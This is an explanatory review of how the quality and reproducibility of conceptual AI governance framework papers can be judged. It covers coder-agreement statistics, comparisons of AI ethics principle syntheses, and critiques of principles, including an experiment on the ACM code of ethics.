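# Quality and reproducibility of conceptual AI governance frameworks in academic literature

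## What a framework paper is, and what quality and reproducibility mean for one

AI governance covers the rules, roles and procedures through which organisations and governments control how people build and use artificial intelligence. Since about 2016, academics in computer science, law, medicine, business and other disciplines have published papers on how to govern AI, and many of these propose a framework, which is a structure of principles, layers, roles or stages for an organisation to follow. A framework paper is one whose main contribution is such a structure. Many are conceptual, meaning that they rely on argument or a reading of other texts and present no new data on whether the proposal works. Readers cannot judge such a paper as they would a drug trial, so the usual terms for scientific merit, "quality" and "reproducibility", need defining before anyone can apply them.

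Framework papers tend to follow a similar structure. They claim a gap in existing work, summarise the literature, present a diagram of layers or principles, walk through an illustrative case, and call for future testing. *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems* (Alami, Pozelli Sabio and colleagues, 2026) is a careful example with most of these parts. The team argues that most governance frameworks for health systems miss how many-sided real governance is. They searched eight academic databases and other sources, screened 10,175 records and kept 19 frameworks, then built an integrative model of their own. They registered their protocol before collecting data, and two reviewers selected the documents independently. These precautions applied to the literature review, and the team left it to future researchers to test whether hospitals that adopt the model govern their software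 any better.

An illustrative case provides only limited evidence about a framework, though it can look like a test. In *Governance by Design* (2026), which takes its categories from the sociologist Talcott Parsons, two raters went through the institutions of an online society of AI agents and marked which cells of the paper's grid those institutions filled. An exercise like this can show that people are able to fill in the grid and where they hesitate, but not that doing so helps anyone govern better. An invented case shows even less, because an invented organisation never runs into a step it cannot carry out.

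### Principle, framework, tool and law

Suppose a hospital wants to buy software that reads chest X-rays and flags suspected tumours. A principle is a general value that the software should respect, such as fairness, which here means serving all groups of patients equally well. Few people on the purchasing committee would object to that, but they couldn't work out from it what to do next.

A framework sets out tasks and who is responsible for them. It might require a risk assessment before the contract is signed, name the people who must approve the purchase, and make one department responsible for monitoring the error rate afterwards. A responsible AI tool helps with one of those tasks. It could be a form on which the vendor records whose X-rays it used for testing, or a software package that compares the rate of missed tumours in men and women.

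The hospital can drop any of these at will, unlike a law. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the European Union's AI Act prohibits systems that pose unacceptable risks, sets mandatory requirements for high-risk systems, and only encourages voluntary codes for the rest. Whether the X-ray software counts as high-risk depends partly on separate product legislation and on whether that legislation requires an assessment by an outside body. In the experiments of *Self-Service or Not?* (2026), practitioners had trouble with this sort of question, especially non-experts. For help, they turned most often to a set of correctly classified examples with the reasoning written out.

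Authors use these terms differently. Alami and colleagues say that ethical principles provide the "what" and governance frameworks the "how". Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, a systematic review of tools, say that frameworks provide the "what" and "why" and tools the "how". Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024), in *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, add that toolmakers sometimes call their tools frameworks. These differences affect what a statistic describes. Kuehnert and colleagues excluded purely conceptual papers, so their figures describe tools and are at best indirect evidence about framework papers.

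### Why "reproducibility" needs restating

The term "reproducibility" comes from experimental and computational science. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines it as getting consistent results from the same data, code, methods and conditions of analysis, and uses "replicability" for consistent results across studies that each collect their own data. Some disciplines use the two words the other way round. *What does research reproducibility mean?* (Goodman, Fanelli and Ioannidis, 2016) describes the terminology as unsettled across the sciences and warns that treating reproducibility as a stand-in for truth can cause misunderstandings.

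A conceptual paper has no dataset to recompute and no code to rerun. There are still things that other people could repeat:

- They could rerun the literature search and the coding, which is the sorting of documents or passages into categories.
- They could take the same sources and the same stated method and see whether they arrive at much the same framework. If they do, the framework has a reproducible derivation.
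- Two people could apply the finished framework to the same AI system and compare verdicts. If the verdicts are much the same, the framework has consistent application.
- If someone has observed an effect of using the framework, others could look for that effect elsewhere.

*Replicability and replication in the humanities* (Peels, 2019) distinguishes replicability, which means that somebody could repeat the study, from replication, which means that somebody did and got results that agree. A framework paper with a full methods section may be replicable, but replication requires a second team.

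Even rerunning a published search can return a noticeably different number of records. In *Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses* (Hamilton, McKenzie and colleagues, 2026), two information specialists, each with more than 25 years of experience, repeated the database searches of ten reviews of health interventions. They could rerun 45 of the 46 searches. For the 43 with a published record count, one specialist's count differed from the original by more than 10% in 25 searches, and the other's in 21. These were favourable cases, since the team chose only reviews that had printed their full search strategies. The discrepancies seldom changed the pooled medical result meaningfully. In a framework built from a literature, themes that occur in most of the documents may likewise survive a repeated search, but a layer that rests on one document disappears if the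 second search misses it.

### Coding and Krippendorff's alpha

After the search comes the coding, and here researchers usually report how well two or more coders agreed. The simplest measure is the percentage of items on which they gave the same answer. It flatters them, because two people who guessed would also agree some of the time. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives its general form:

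alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement at chance level gives 0.

Suppose two coders judge whether each of 10 documents contains a certain principle. Both say yes on 5 documents, both say no on 3, and they differ on 2. Raw agreement is 80%, so observed disagreement is 0.20. The chance term is based on all 20 judgments pooled together, 12 yeses and 8 noes. The probability of drawing one yes and one no at random from that pool is (2 × 12 × 8) ÷ (20 × 19), or about 0.505. Alpha is then 1 − (0.20 ÷ 0.505), or about 0.60. Social scientists commonly rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and draw only tentative conclusions from data between 0.667 and 0.80, so this coding exercise would fall short of both thresholds despite its 80% raw agreement.

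The gap between raw agreement and alpha widens when nearly every document falls in the same category. If both coders had said yes on 8 documents and disagreed on the other 2, raw agreement would still be 80%. But their 20 answers would include 18 yeses and 2 noes, the disagreement expected by chance would be about 0.19, and alpha would fall just below zero. Anyone who counts popular principles will face this problem. Alami and colleagues, for example, found ethical principles or values in 17 of their 19 frameworks.

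Both numbers are worth having, as a larger exercise shows. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), volunteers coded reports on evaluations of AI models, and pairs of volunteers agreed exactly on 333 of 390 double-coded items (85.4%). Alpha was 0.75 for reports released with a model and 0.83 for later ones. On a small subset of their tools, Kuehnert and colleagues reached 0.883 for labelling the stages of AI development that tools address and 0.824 for labelling the roles. Such a figure measures how consistently two people labelled the tools, not how good the tools are.

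### Derivation, application and effect

High agreement on codes does not guarantee a reproducible derivation, because building a framework also involves deciding which themes belong together, which sit above others, and how many boxes the diagram needs. Armstrong and colleagues (1997) asked six researchers to identify themes in the same focus-group transcript. They agreed closely on the basic themes, but each packaged them differently. The transcript was not about AI, but the result is a problem for framework papers, because their contribution lies largely in the packaging. Two teams could read the same fifty documents and find the same concerns about bias and oversight, yet one could publish a four-layer pyramid and the other a seven-stage cycle.

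A second team often could not even attempt a replication. In *Replication and replicability as epistemic opportunity for the humanities*, Rulkens, Peels and colleagues (2026) repeated a 1990s study on the attribution of two Rembrandt portraits. The original publications had no methods section, so the team had to reconstruct the protocol, partly by interviewing the original researchers. The largest gaps concerned the expert meeting and how its participants had reached their decision. A framework developed in an expert workshop has the same weakness unless the authors record who proposed what and why some proposals were dropped.

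How much a failed derivation should count against a framework is debatable. Peels holds that replication is possible in much of the humanities, but he allows that it may not be in deductive work such as parts of ethics, and that scholars with different background assumptions may reach different results from the same text. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* (2021) goes further and points to fields that seek results tied to a context and open to several interpretations. So two different frameworks from one literature may both be sound. In that case, a paper should present its framework as one of several ways to arrange the literature, rather than as the structure the literature contains, and give a reason for preferring it.

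Consistent application is easier to test, and some recent papers have tested it on a small scale for frameworks with a scoring scheme. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored 30 instances of security controls from 0 to 3. They agreed exactly on 60% and came within one level on 96.7%. Cohen's kappa, another chance-corrected measure, was 0.58 or 0.73, depending on how heavily the calculation penalizes near misses. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that two raters agreed exactly on five of seven governance mechanisms. With so few items, that count is a more honest summary than kappa, which ranges from 0.53 to 0.74 for the same ratings depending on the weighting. The weighting that yields 0.74 was fixed before the ratings were compared, and the paper also discloses the other values.

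The raters' disagreements are more informative than the coefficients. The security assessors disagreed mostly when a control appeared in narrative documentation but had no dedicated artefact that they could inspect. The raters in *Governance by Design* disagreed over whether the public announcement of a foundation counted as governance infrastructure. Both pairs had to decide how to score a stated intention. The hospital will face the same problem when the vendor's brochure promises "continuous monitoring" and one committee member ticks the box while another asks to see the monitoring reports.

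Raters can also disagree about how to classify legal requirements. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), four raters sorted 87 requirements for high-risk systems under the EU AI Act into three classes. Their agreement was 0.69 on a multi-rater kappa, and agreement between individual pairs ranged from 0.46 to 0.83. For *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026), a panel scored vendors from 1 to 10, but nobody kept the individual scores, so agreement could not be calculated. The paper lists this as a required improvement. Agreement also cannot be calculated for a framework that consists only of a diagram, because it produces no judgments to compare.

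The last sense of reproducibility, and the closest to ordinary science, is whether an effect recurs. If one hospital missed fewer tumours because it followed a framework, researchers could ask whether a second hospital, with other staff and patients, gets the same benefit. A conceptual paper reports no measured benefit, so this test does not yet apply to it.

### Four kinds of quality

Reproducibility and quality are separate. Rulkens and colleagues note that researchers can reproduce invalid results, because repeating a study also repeats the flaws in its design. Similarly, two assessors may give the X-ray software identical marks on a checklist that doesn't cover whether the software works on the hospital's own patients.

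The quality of a framework paper depends partly on its method, which includes how the authors searched, selected and coded their sources, and how fully they reported it. It also depends on whether the paper's conclusions follow from defensible premises. Mertz (2019), in *How to tackle the conundrum of quality appraisal in systematic reviews*, points out that an article may satisfy every criterion of good reporting and still contain weak arguments, and he found no accepted standard for appraising literature of this kind. A framework paper can therefore search the literature impeccably without giving a good reason for dividing its framework into, for example, five layers.

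Usability and effectiveness are properties of the framework in use. Usability is how easily the intended users can apply it, and effectiveness is whether using it causes the intended change in real work. Berman and colleagues insist on causation, which is hard to show. If hospitals with a governance framework buy better software, it may be because careful hospitals are more likely to adopt a framework. Berman and colleagues also repeat an older observation from research on software design, that a tool can be usable but useless. The purchasing committee might fill in a one-page form in ten minutes, like it, and buy the same system it would have bought without the form.

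Authors often call any check on usability or effectiveness "validation". Kuehnert and colleagues accepted anything from a hypothetical case study to results from real use as a check, but only 36.3% of the tools they reviewed mentioned one.

The lack of an experiment is not in itself a defect in a framework paper, because much of what these papers contain is normative, meaning it concerns what people ought to do. Suppose an author argues that a hospital must tell patients when software has contributed to a diagnosis, because patients cannot consent to what they do not know about. No trial could settle that, but a reader can test it by asking whether the premise about consent is true, whether it covers this case, and whether the author has answered the obvious objections, such as that hospitals do not tell patients about every other instrument they use. If the same author also claims that disclosure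 will increase patients' trust, that is a prediction about how people behave. Testing it takes data, and it may be false even if the argument about consent is good.

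## 2016 to 2023: Principles multiply, and the counts of them differ

Companies, ministries, professional bodies and campaign groups wrote most of the early statements of AI principles. *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of ethics guidelines from around the world by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), collected 84 such documents, about 88% of them released after 2016. Private companies had issued 19, government agencies 18, and academic or research institutions nine. Counts of principles documents therefore cover mostly corporate and official texts and few academic framework papers.

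Publication of AI principles peaked in 2018. Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2023) dated 61 of the 200 documents in *Worldwide AI ethics* to that year and 129 to the years 2017 to 2019. Jessica Fjeld, lead author of a study at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, recalled that in early 2018 she felt she was "hearing about a new set of AI principles every other day" (Berkman Klein Center, 2020). When she skimmed them, she noticed recurring vocabulary but couldn't tell how similar the documents were.

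*A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (Floridi and Cowls, 2019) argues that most lists of AI principles would be redundant if they agreed, while differences between them would confuse readers and an organisation could choose the list that suited it. Several teams counted the principles and merged those that looked alike to find out whether the lists agreed.

### How five teams made their lists

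Of the five syntheses, Floridi and Cowls's is most clearly a framework paper. They used only six documents. They wanted recent statements about AI and society as a whole, from reputable organisations with a mixed membership and at least national reach. They counted 47 principles in the six, leaving out five of the 23 Asilomar principles, which came out of a 2017 conference, and five of the eight tenets of the Partnership on AI, an association of technology companies and other groups. They compared the 47 with four principles long used in medical ethics: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy and justice. These four did not cover the demand that people should understand AI systems and know who answers for them, so Floridi and Cowls added a fifth, explicability.

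Fjeld and colleagues compared 36 prominent documents and grouped their contents into eight themes. Corrêa and colleagues report that fairness and non-discrimination appeared in all 36, privacy and accountability in 97% each, transparency and explainability in 94%, safety and security in 81%, professional responsibility in 78%, and human control of technology and the promotion of human values in 69% each.

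Jobin and colleagues searched much more widely and published a tally for every step. They found 27 documents through four web pages that collect links, and 28 more through Google searches on six phrases, such as "AI principles". They found 15 of those 28 only because they checked the first 200 results for each phrase. They found another 17 through references in those documents and 12 more during the analysis. One researcher then tagged all the relevant text, which produced 3,457 codes, 1,180 of them about ethical principles. Two researchers sorted these into 13 categories, then merged two into others with similar meanings, leaving 11.

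Hagendorff (2020), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, closely compared major guidelines, including what they left out. He searched six databases and search engines, followed up references, and checked the results against AlgorithmWatch's inventory. He excluded documents more than five years old, most national ones and most corporate ones, but kept the short lists from Google, Microsoft, DeepMind, OpenAI and IBM because media coverage had made them well known. He then coded the remaining 22 documents for 22 issues. He counted an issue as covered only if the document discussed it in at least one paragraph, unless the whole document consisted of brief mentions.

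Some later papers put Hagendorff's sample at 21 documents because that is how many he compared in the preprint (Hagendorff, 2019). For the journal version, he added a new report by the AI Now Institute, a research group, which brought the total to 22. Corrêa and colleagues report that he compared 21 documents and found accountability, privacy and justice in 77% of them. But the preprint lists each of these in 17 documents, which is 81% of 21. The 77% comes from dividing the preprint's 17 by the journal version's 22.

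For their own list, Corrêa and colleagues combined the AlgorithmWatch inventory (167 documents) with a collection called Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles (90), removed duplicates, and searched the web for more. This gave them 200 documents from 37 countries. Each team member read a share of them, looking for 17 principles taken from earlier syntheses. One member then reviewed everyone's work, and the team merged similar principles and added new ones. They kept a principle only if it occurred more than ten times and could not be merged into an existing category. The final list also had 17 entries, but the team had combined accessibility, diversity and inclusion into one, merged auditability with transparency, dropped solidarity, and added children's rights, education, labour rights and truthfulness.

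| Synthesis | Documents | How an item got onto the list | Items | Where explainability went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floridi and Cowls | 6 | Fit with four principles of medical ethics, plus one addition | 5 | Into explicability, together with accountability |
| Fjeld and colleagues | 36 | Grouping into themes | 8 | Together with transparency |
| Jobin and colleagues | 84 | Sorting of 1,180 codes into categories | 11 | Into transparency |
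| Hagendorff | 22 | Discussion in at least one paragraph (less for very short documents) | 22 | Separate from transparency |
| Corrêa and colleagues | 200 | More than ten mentions, and no fit with another item | 17 | Together with transparency and auditability |

### What one decision about explainability does

Suppose one guideline requires a bank to tell customers that software assessed their loan applications, and another requires it to tell them why the software turned them down. A reviewer could count these as two principles, disclosure and explainability, or as one, transparency. Jobin and colleagues put explainability, interpretability, communication and disclosure in a single category of transparency. Hagendorff counted transparency and openness, which he found in 16 of his 22 documents, separately from explainability and interpretability, which he found in 10.

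Whether transparency and explainability are counted as one principle or two can change which principle ranks first. In Hagendorff's preprint, privacy, accountability and fairness tie for first place with 17 of 21 documents each, and transparency has 15. Three documents are marked for explainability but not transparency: IBM's guide for designers, the policy principles of an industry council, and *AI4People* (2018), a set of recommendations from a European forum that Floridi chaired. Merging the two rows would produce an item that covers 18 documents and ranks first, and would shorten the list from 22 issues to 21. Transparency is also the most common principle in the review by Jobin and colleagues, where it occurs in 73 of 84 documents. Part of the apparent disagreement between the two studies about the leading principle therefore comes from where they draw the line between transparency and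 explainability.

The count of 11 also depends on how the principles are grouped. Jobin and colleagues would have counted 12 principles in the same 84 documents if they had separated explainability from transparency, and 10 if they had followed Floridi and Cowls and put transparency and accountability under one heading.

### Thresholds and samples

The counts also depend on how many documents must mention a principle before it is listed. Hagendorff included some issues that only two documents discussed, such as the hidden costs of AI in human labour and energy. If he had required more than ten mentions, as Corrêa and colleagues did, he would have listed eight issues instead of 22. Explainability, with exactly ten mentions, would no longer have been a separate item but would still have been covered under transparency. The same threshold would have removed only solidarity, with six mentions,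 from the list of Jobin and colleagues. Their abstract names only the five principles that occur in more than half of their documents: transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence, responsibility, and privacy. A fixed threshold is also easier to meet in a larger sample. Eleven documents make up half of Hagendorff's sample, but only about one in eighteen of the 200 that Corrêa and colleagues reviewed.

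Privacy appears in 56% of the documents that Jobin and colleagues collected, 82% of Hagendorff's and 97% of Fjeld's. Much of the gap probably comes from how the documents were selected. Hagendorff looked for documents that tried to cover the whole field, and Fjeld's team looked for prominent ones, so a narrow text that omitted privacy was less likely to be included. Jobin and colleagues were less selective and included institutional documents that expressed an ethical position on AI, whether or not they were well known. *An exploratory qualitative analysis of AI ethics guidelines* (2022) covers 70 documents from academia, NGOs and companies, but excludes government texts, which made up a fifth of the 84 documents in Jobin and colleagues' sample.

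Corrêa and colleagues reasonably object to selecting documents by prominence when the aim is to measure consensus, since famous, well-connected and mostly Western organisations are likely to have read one another's work. But their own larger sample did not solve the problem. It contains one document from Africa and seven from Latin America, and the team suspects that the languages and databases it used are part of the reason.

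Counting by document is also odd, because documents vary so much in length. Hagendorff counts Microsoft's principles, which his table lists at 75 words, and a treatise by the engineers' association IEEE, listed at more than 108,000, as one document each. He also counts an early version and the first full edition of the treatise separately, and includes four annual reports from the AI Now Institute, so two organisations produced six of his 22 documents.

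Comparing the totals cannot show whether any of these lists was derived reproducibly, because each team changed both the documents and the rules.

### Second readers, agreement figures and data

The four articles provide little evidence of how reliable their coding was. Jobin and colleagues describe their content analysis as the independent work of two researchers, but in their step-by-step account, one person did the first round of tagging and the second joined for the grouping. They give no figure for how often the two agreed. In Corrêa and colleagues' study, the person who checked the coding reviewed answers that colleagues had already given, and the team settled doubtful cases by discussion, which makes the coding more uniform but doesn't measure agreement. Hagendorff is the sole author of his paper. Floridi and Cowls do not explain who assigned the 47 principles to the five headings.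 None of the four articles reports Krippendorff's alpha or a similar coefficient, so readers can't tell how often two careful people would have put the same passage under "justice".

Openness about data varies more. Corrêa and colleagues released their dataset, their code and an interactive dashboard. They call the earlier studies irreproducible, saying that none released a dataset that would let others replicate the findings. This is too harsh on Hagendorff, whose table shows every mark he gave to every document, so anyone can merge two of his rows and recount. However, readers can't recover the paragraph behind each mark. Jobin and colleagues printed the names of all 84 documents and the terms they gathered under each principle, but their article does not show which document contains which principle in a form that others can recombine.

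### Is the convergence a finding?

In a single sentence of their abstract, Jobin and colleagues reported a "global convergence" around their five leading principles and "substantive divergence" over what the principles mean, why they matter, whom they concern and how to carry them out. *Value Pluralism in the AI Ethics Debate* criticizes the syntheses for concentrating on convergence. The criticism fits Floridi and Cowls, who found the overlap "impressive and reassuring", although they also urged caution about it. It is less fair to Jobin and colleagues, who spend most of their results section on the differences.

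The coding may well have produced some of the agreement, because broad categories match more documents. Jobin and colleagues grouped well over a dozen terms under "justice and fairness", including equality, diversity, accessibility, redress and non-discrimination. A company that promises unbiased training data and a regulator that demands a right of appeal both count as supporting the principle, though the company might challenge the regulator's demand in court. The documents counted under "responsibility" variously name developers, designers, institutions or industry as accountable, and they disagree on whether an AI system could be accountable in the way a person is. However, breadth doesn't fully explain how often a principle appears. Privacy is a narrow category but appears in more than half of the documents, while "freedom and autonomy", which covers seven terms, appears in 34 of 84.

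Documents counted under privacy can treat it differently. Corrêa and colleagues repeat a comparison from Fjeld's study between two official documents from 2018. A Chinese white paper on standards mentions that AI may obtain more information about people than they consented to give, while an Indian strategy paper argues that the public must become aware enough to give effective consent. The two would support different answers on whether a hospital may infer a patient's illness from shopping data.

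Existing categories also influenced the coding. Floridi and Cowls started from medical ethics. Jobin and colleagues drew their codes from the text but used the ethical literature to group them, and their list also contains beneficence, non-maleficence, justice and autonomy. Corrêa and colleagues' readers had a list from earlier syntheses to refer to. Some of the resemblance between later and earlier lists therefore comes from reusing categories.

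The documents were not independent of one another either. Floridi and Cowls write that the AI4People forum adopted their framework, that the European Commission's expert group on AI later adopted most of it, and that the group's guidelines then influenced the OECD's recommendation, which reached 42 countries. The article discloses that Floridi chaired the forum and sat on the expert group. Its table shows all five principles in these three later documents, but this is weak evidence that other people arrived at the framework separately, because documents based on it would be expected to contain its principles. The forum's paper and the expert group's guidelines are also among the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues reviewed and in Hagendorff's sample. Vayena, one of Jobin's two co-authors, had been on AI4People's scientific committee.

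Agreement shaped by this kind of influence is still real, because governments that endorse a text have agreed to it, whoever drafted it. But if 42 governments agree through negotiation and imitation, their agreement is not evidence that many separate groups thought about AI and found the same values.

### A map that others can rerun

In *Mapping AI Ethics*, Gornet, Delarue and colleagues (2024) tried to make the process depend less on judgment. They gathered 730 documents listed in earlier studies or public repositories. In stages, they excluded 53 they could not obtain, 69 that were drafts or not in English, 98 that did not deal with AI and its ethics, and 74 that made no recommendations, which left 436. Four annotators shared the work. To check consistency, three of them labelled a tenth of the documents a second time without seeing the first labels. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for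 several raters, was 0.712, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.577 to 0.847. This measures agreement on the annotation of whole documents, so it does not show whether people would agree on the principles inside them.

The team analysed the contents with software that cut the texts into short segments and grouped segments that used the same words. This produced six clusters: two technical, two about law and policy, one about business and innovation, and one generic. The team tried segment lengths from 2 to 200 to check whether the clusters were stable. They released the list of documents, including the rejected ones, and the code that downloads and processes the texts. Copyright prevented them from publishing the texts themselves, so a later team won't be able to download any document that has disappeared from the web.

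When Gornet and colleagues filtered this collection with the keywords of Jobin and colleagues, the order of the principles changed. Trust, eighth in the earlier review, came first with 279 documents, and transparency came second with 257. Justice and fairness, previously second, appeared in only 78. Trust probably ranked higher because writers use the word in many contexts, and a human coder can exclude a passing reference to customers' trust that a keyword filter would count.

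The software count also depends on choices about how to select documents. Forms of the word "fair" occur in 72% of the 436 documents, but the subset for justice and fairness contains 18% of them. The word "privacy" occurs in 305 documents and the privacy subset has only 106, so the filter cannot have selected every document that uses the word. The count for explainability depends even more on the keywords. Words such as "explainable" and "explanation" occur in 67% of the documents, while a search for the technical terms "XAI", "LIME" and "SHAP" finds about 4%. Both searches are reproducible, but researchers still have to decide which one measures support for explainability.

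The project's most useful contribution to the dispute may be its table showing how far the samples overlap. Jobin and colleagues' collection includes all six of Floridi and Cowls's documents, 18 of Hagendorff's 21, and 20 of Fjeld's. (The table lists 37 documents for Fjeld and 83 for Jobin, while their own papers count 36 and 84.) So the syntheses are partly repeated readings of the same texts. This is also true of Gornet and colleagues' work, because they deliberately used only documents that others had already listed.

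### Different lists for different uses

There is a reasonable defence of this variety. Five headings are easy to remember, and Floridi and Cowls meant theirs as a structure for others to write laws, standards and sector rules within. Hagendorff was looking for omissions, which a short list would have obscured by putting hidden labour and energy use under "justice" or "beneficence". Corrêa and colleagues wanted users to compare regions and types of institution, so it was useful to list labour rights and children's rights separately.

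The lists also overlap more than their totals suggest. Floridi and Cowls discuss privacy under non-maleficence, dignity and sustainability under beneficence, and solidarity under justice, and their explicability covers both transparency and accountability. Ten of the 11 principles of Jobin and colleagues therefore fit under their five headings, and only trust has no obvious place. Gornet and colleagues also found privacy, transparency, fairness, accountability and safety in every one of the earlier meta-analyses they compared. Because those meta-analyses share so many documents, their agreement is weaker evidence than a series of independent confirmations, but the teams used different rules and still found the same topics. The organisations in these samples probably raise the same subjects. It is much more doubtful that they want the same things done, and Ienca and Vayena (2020), who also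 worked on the review of 84 documents, still described a debate over what "ethical AI" is and what it requires.

A list of principles causes problems when it is used for a purpose it wasn't designed for. In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used the 11 principles of Jobin and colleagues as the features to compare in a choice experiment with 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia. Participants valued privacy, justice and fairness, and transparency most overall. Because that list includes explainability under transparency, a designer cannot easily tell from the ranking whether people wanted reasons for a decision or just a notice that a machine had made it.

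*Crossing the principle-practice gap in AI ethics with ethical problem-solving* (2024) uses the 17 principles of Corrêa and colleagues as the basis for assessing AI systems and making recommendations. This turns a description of what organisations had written into a standard for what developers should do, which needs its own justification because frequency is a poor guide to importance. For example, solidarity occurs in six of 84 documents and is missing from the later list of 17, but Jobin and colleagues thought it deserved more attention.

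## 2018 to 2026: Critics attack principles, and authors turn to tools

From 2018 onwards, critics asked whether AI principles change what companies build. Developers could ignore the principles even if every list were identical. The critics mainly had corporate and official lists in mind, but several of their objections also apply to academic framework papers. Most critics argued from comparisons and examples and had little data, so their own papers are largely conceptual too.

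### The comparison with medicine

Floridi and Cowls had based their five headings on medical ethics. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argued that principles guide doctors because medicine also has a shared aim, a long professional history, proven ways of turning principles into practice, and legal and professional accountability. AI development has none of these to a comparable degree, so he concluded that a similar list of principles may be much less effective for AI.

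Doctors and patients broadly want the patient to be healthy, and doctors have a formal duty to put the patient's interests first. A company that sells loan-scoring software has no such duty to the applicants its software rejects, and its main duty is to its shareholders. Mittelstadt anticipated the objection that hospitals also watch their budgets and that private companies develop many new treatments. He thought the similarity was superficial because strict regulation protects patients from commercial pressures, while the rules for AI in 2019 were patchy.

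Medicine has also had centuries to work out what a good doctor does, often in response to its failures. The American Medical Association's first code, from 1847, was paternalistic, and later standards gave more weight to patients' autonomy. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on human beings, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study. AI developers come from many disciplines with no such common history, and they may never meet the people their decisions harm.

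Doctors usually apply principles such as beneficence through hospital policies and precedents, which institutions have tested and revised over the years. Mittelstadt found no proven equivalent for AI. He also argued that agreement on a principle does not justify the rules that someone derives from it. For example, everyone may agree that a bank should lend fairly, but one author may propose that its software approve men and women at the same rate, and another that it make mistakes about them at the same rate. The general agreement doesn't support one proposal over the other, so each needs its own argument. A framework paper that cites the convergence reported by Jobin and colleagues must likewise still argue for the steps it proposes.

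As for accountability, a negligent doctor can lose their licence, and patients can sue. The two large computing associations, the ACM and the IEEE, can expel a member, but in most countries that person can keep writing software because the job requires no licence.

The premise about accountability is the easiest to check and the best supported. The premise about shared aims is a matter of degree, and Mittelstadt concedes that principles have not been a complete success even in medicine. His comparison gives good reasons to expect principles to have a weak effect on AI, but it doesn't measure that effect. Beyond better guidance, he called for binding accountability, case studies of AI products in commercial use, licences for developers of high-risk systems, and scrutiny of whole businesses as well as individual developers.

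In *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (2025), the philosopher Emanuele Ratti accepts that AI development is not a profession like medicine, but denies that the principles depend on that likeness. Ratti points out that the best-known defenders of the four medical principles derive them from a common morality that binds everyone, and that building software is human conduct like any other. This answers a doubt about whether the principles apply to developers, but not Mittelstadt's doubt about whether developers will act on them, since people can ignore a duty that binds them.

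Another reply is that principles work slowly, by giving legislators and standard-setters their vocabulary. In *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*, Floridi (2026) mostly criticises non-binding declarations, but he writes that decades of them shaped the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, and that the EU AI Act likewise drew on the work of AI4People and the European Commission's expert group. He took part in both groups, so he isn't neutral. If he is right, a study of developers' behaviour would miss some of what principles achieve. Mittelstadt had allowed for this possibility, writing that one could call the principled approach a success if AI ethics led to a unified legal framework with clear duties towards users. The AI Act goes some way towards that, with binding obligations and penalties, although it does not require software companies to put users first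 as doctors must put patients first.

### An experiment with a code of ethics

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) reports one of the few experiments in this debate. The ACM's code is a general one for computing professionals, not a list of AI principles or a framework paper. The participants were 63 students from a software engineering course and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience. Most of the study's 11 short scenarios came from questions on a programmers' forum and an earlier study of corporate codes. Two resembled real scandals. In one, a developer can take the employer's data home, much as an engineer at the self-driving car company Waymo had taken its code. The other resembled Dieselgate, in which Volkswagen's software cut a car's emissions only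 when it detected an official test.

Participants imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that strong ethical standards were the backbone of its culture. The rest read that the ACM code was the backbone, saw a short version of the code, and could open the full text. For each vignette, everyone chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

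The code made no statistically significant difference to responses to any vignette, among students or professionals. The result was the same when the researchers repeated the analysis with only students who had opened the full code or spent at least 30 seconds on the background page. In an announcement from the researchers' university, NC State (2018), Murphy-Hill still called it admirable for the ACM to keep a robust code up to date, but asked what else the profession could do to promote ethical behaviour.

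The result is weaker evidence against codes than it first appears. The control group had also read that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment compared a specific code with a general appeal to ethics. On one vignette about intellectual property, 35 of the 49 professionals who saw the code chose the first option (71%), compared with 28 of the 56 who did not see it (50%). Among 22 comparisons, a gap like that can easily arise by chance, and it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. But a study this small would also miss many real effects. By a rough calculation, if the code had raised the share choosing an option from 50% to 60%, the researchers would have detected the change less than one time in five.

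McNamara and colleagues also point out that they measured what people said they would do. Participants read a code once, with no boss, deadline or penalty, so the results can show whether the text alone shifts people's answers, but not what happens when a company trains its staff in a code for years and dismisses those who break it. That difference may be decisive, because a meta-analysis cited by Mittelstadt found that merely having a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour, while codes had an effect when organisations built them into their culture and enforced them.

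Later authors claimed more than the experiment showed. Mittelstadt reports that the code has little effect on "day-to-day decision-making", and Luke Munn, another critic of principles, reports that developers "did not alter their established ways of working", but the experiment did not observe anyone at work. The wider literature is also more divided than Mittelstadt's account suggests. He cites a 1996 study by McCabe, Treviño and Butterfield as another case in which a code had little effect, but McNamara and colleagues list it among the studies that found fewer unethical decisions where a code existed.

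The experiment's most suggestive result was a side finding about 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen story behind one vignette. None of them said they would build the software that cheats the test, while the other students were significantly more willing to build it. Judging by the response counts, 42 of the 105 professionals would also have built it, 21 in each group. People may learn more from a memorable scandal than from a code of ethics. However, the researchers did not assign knowledge of the scandal at random, and students who follow such news may have been more cautious to begin with.

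### Are principles useless?

In *The uselessness of AI ethics*, Munn (2022) went further than Mittelstadt and called AI principles useless and even dangerous. He described them as meaningless, isolated and toothless.

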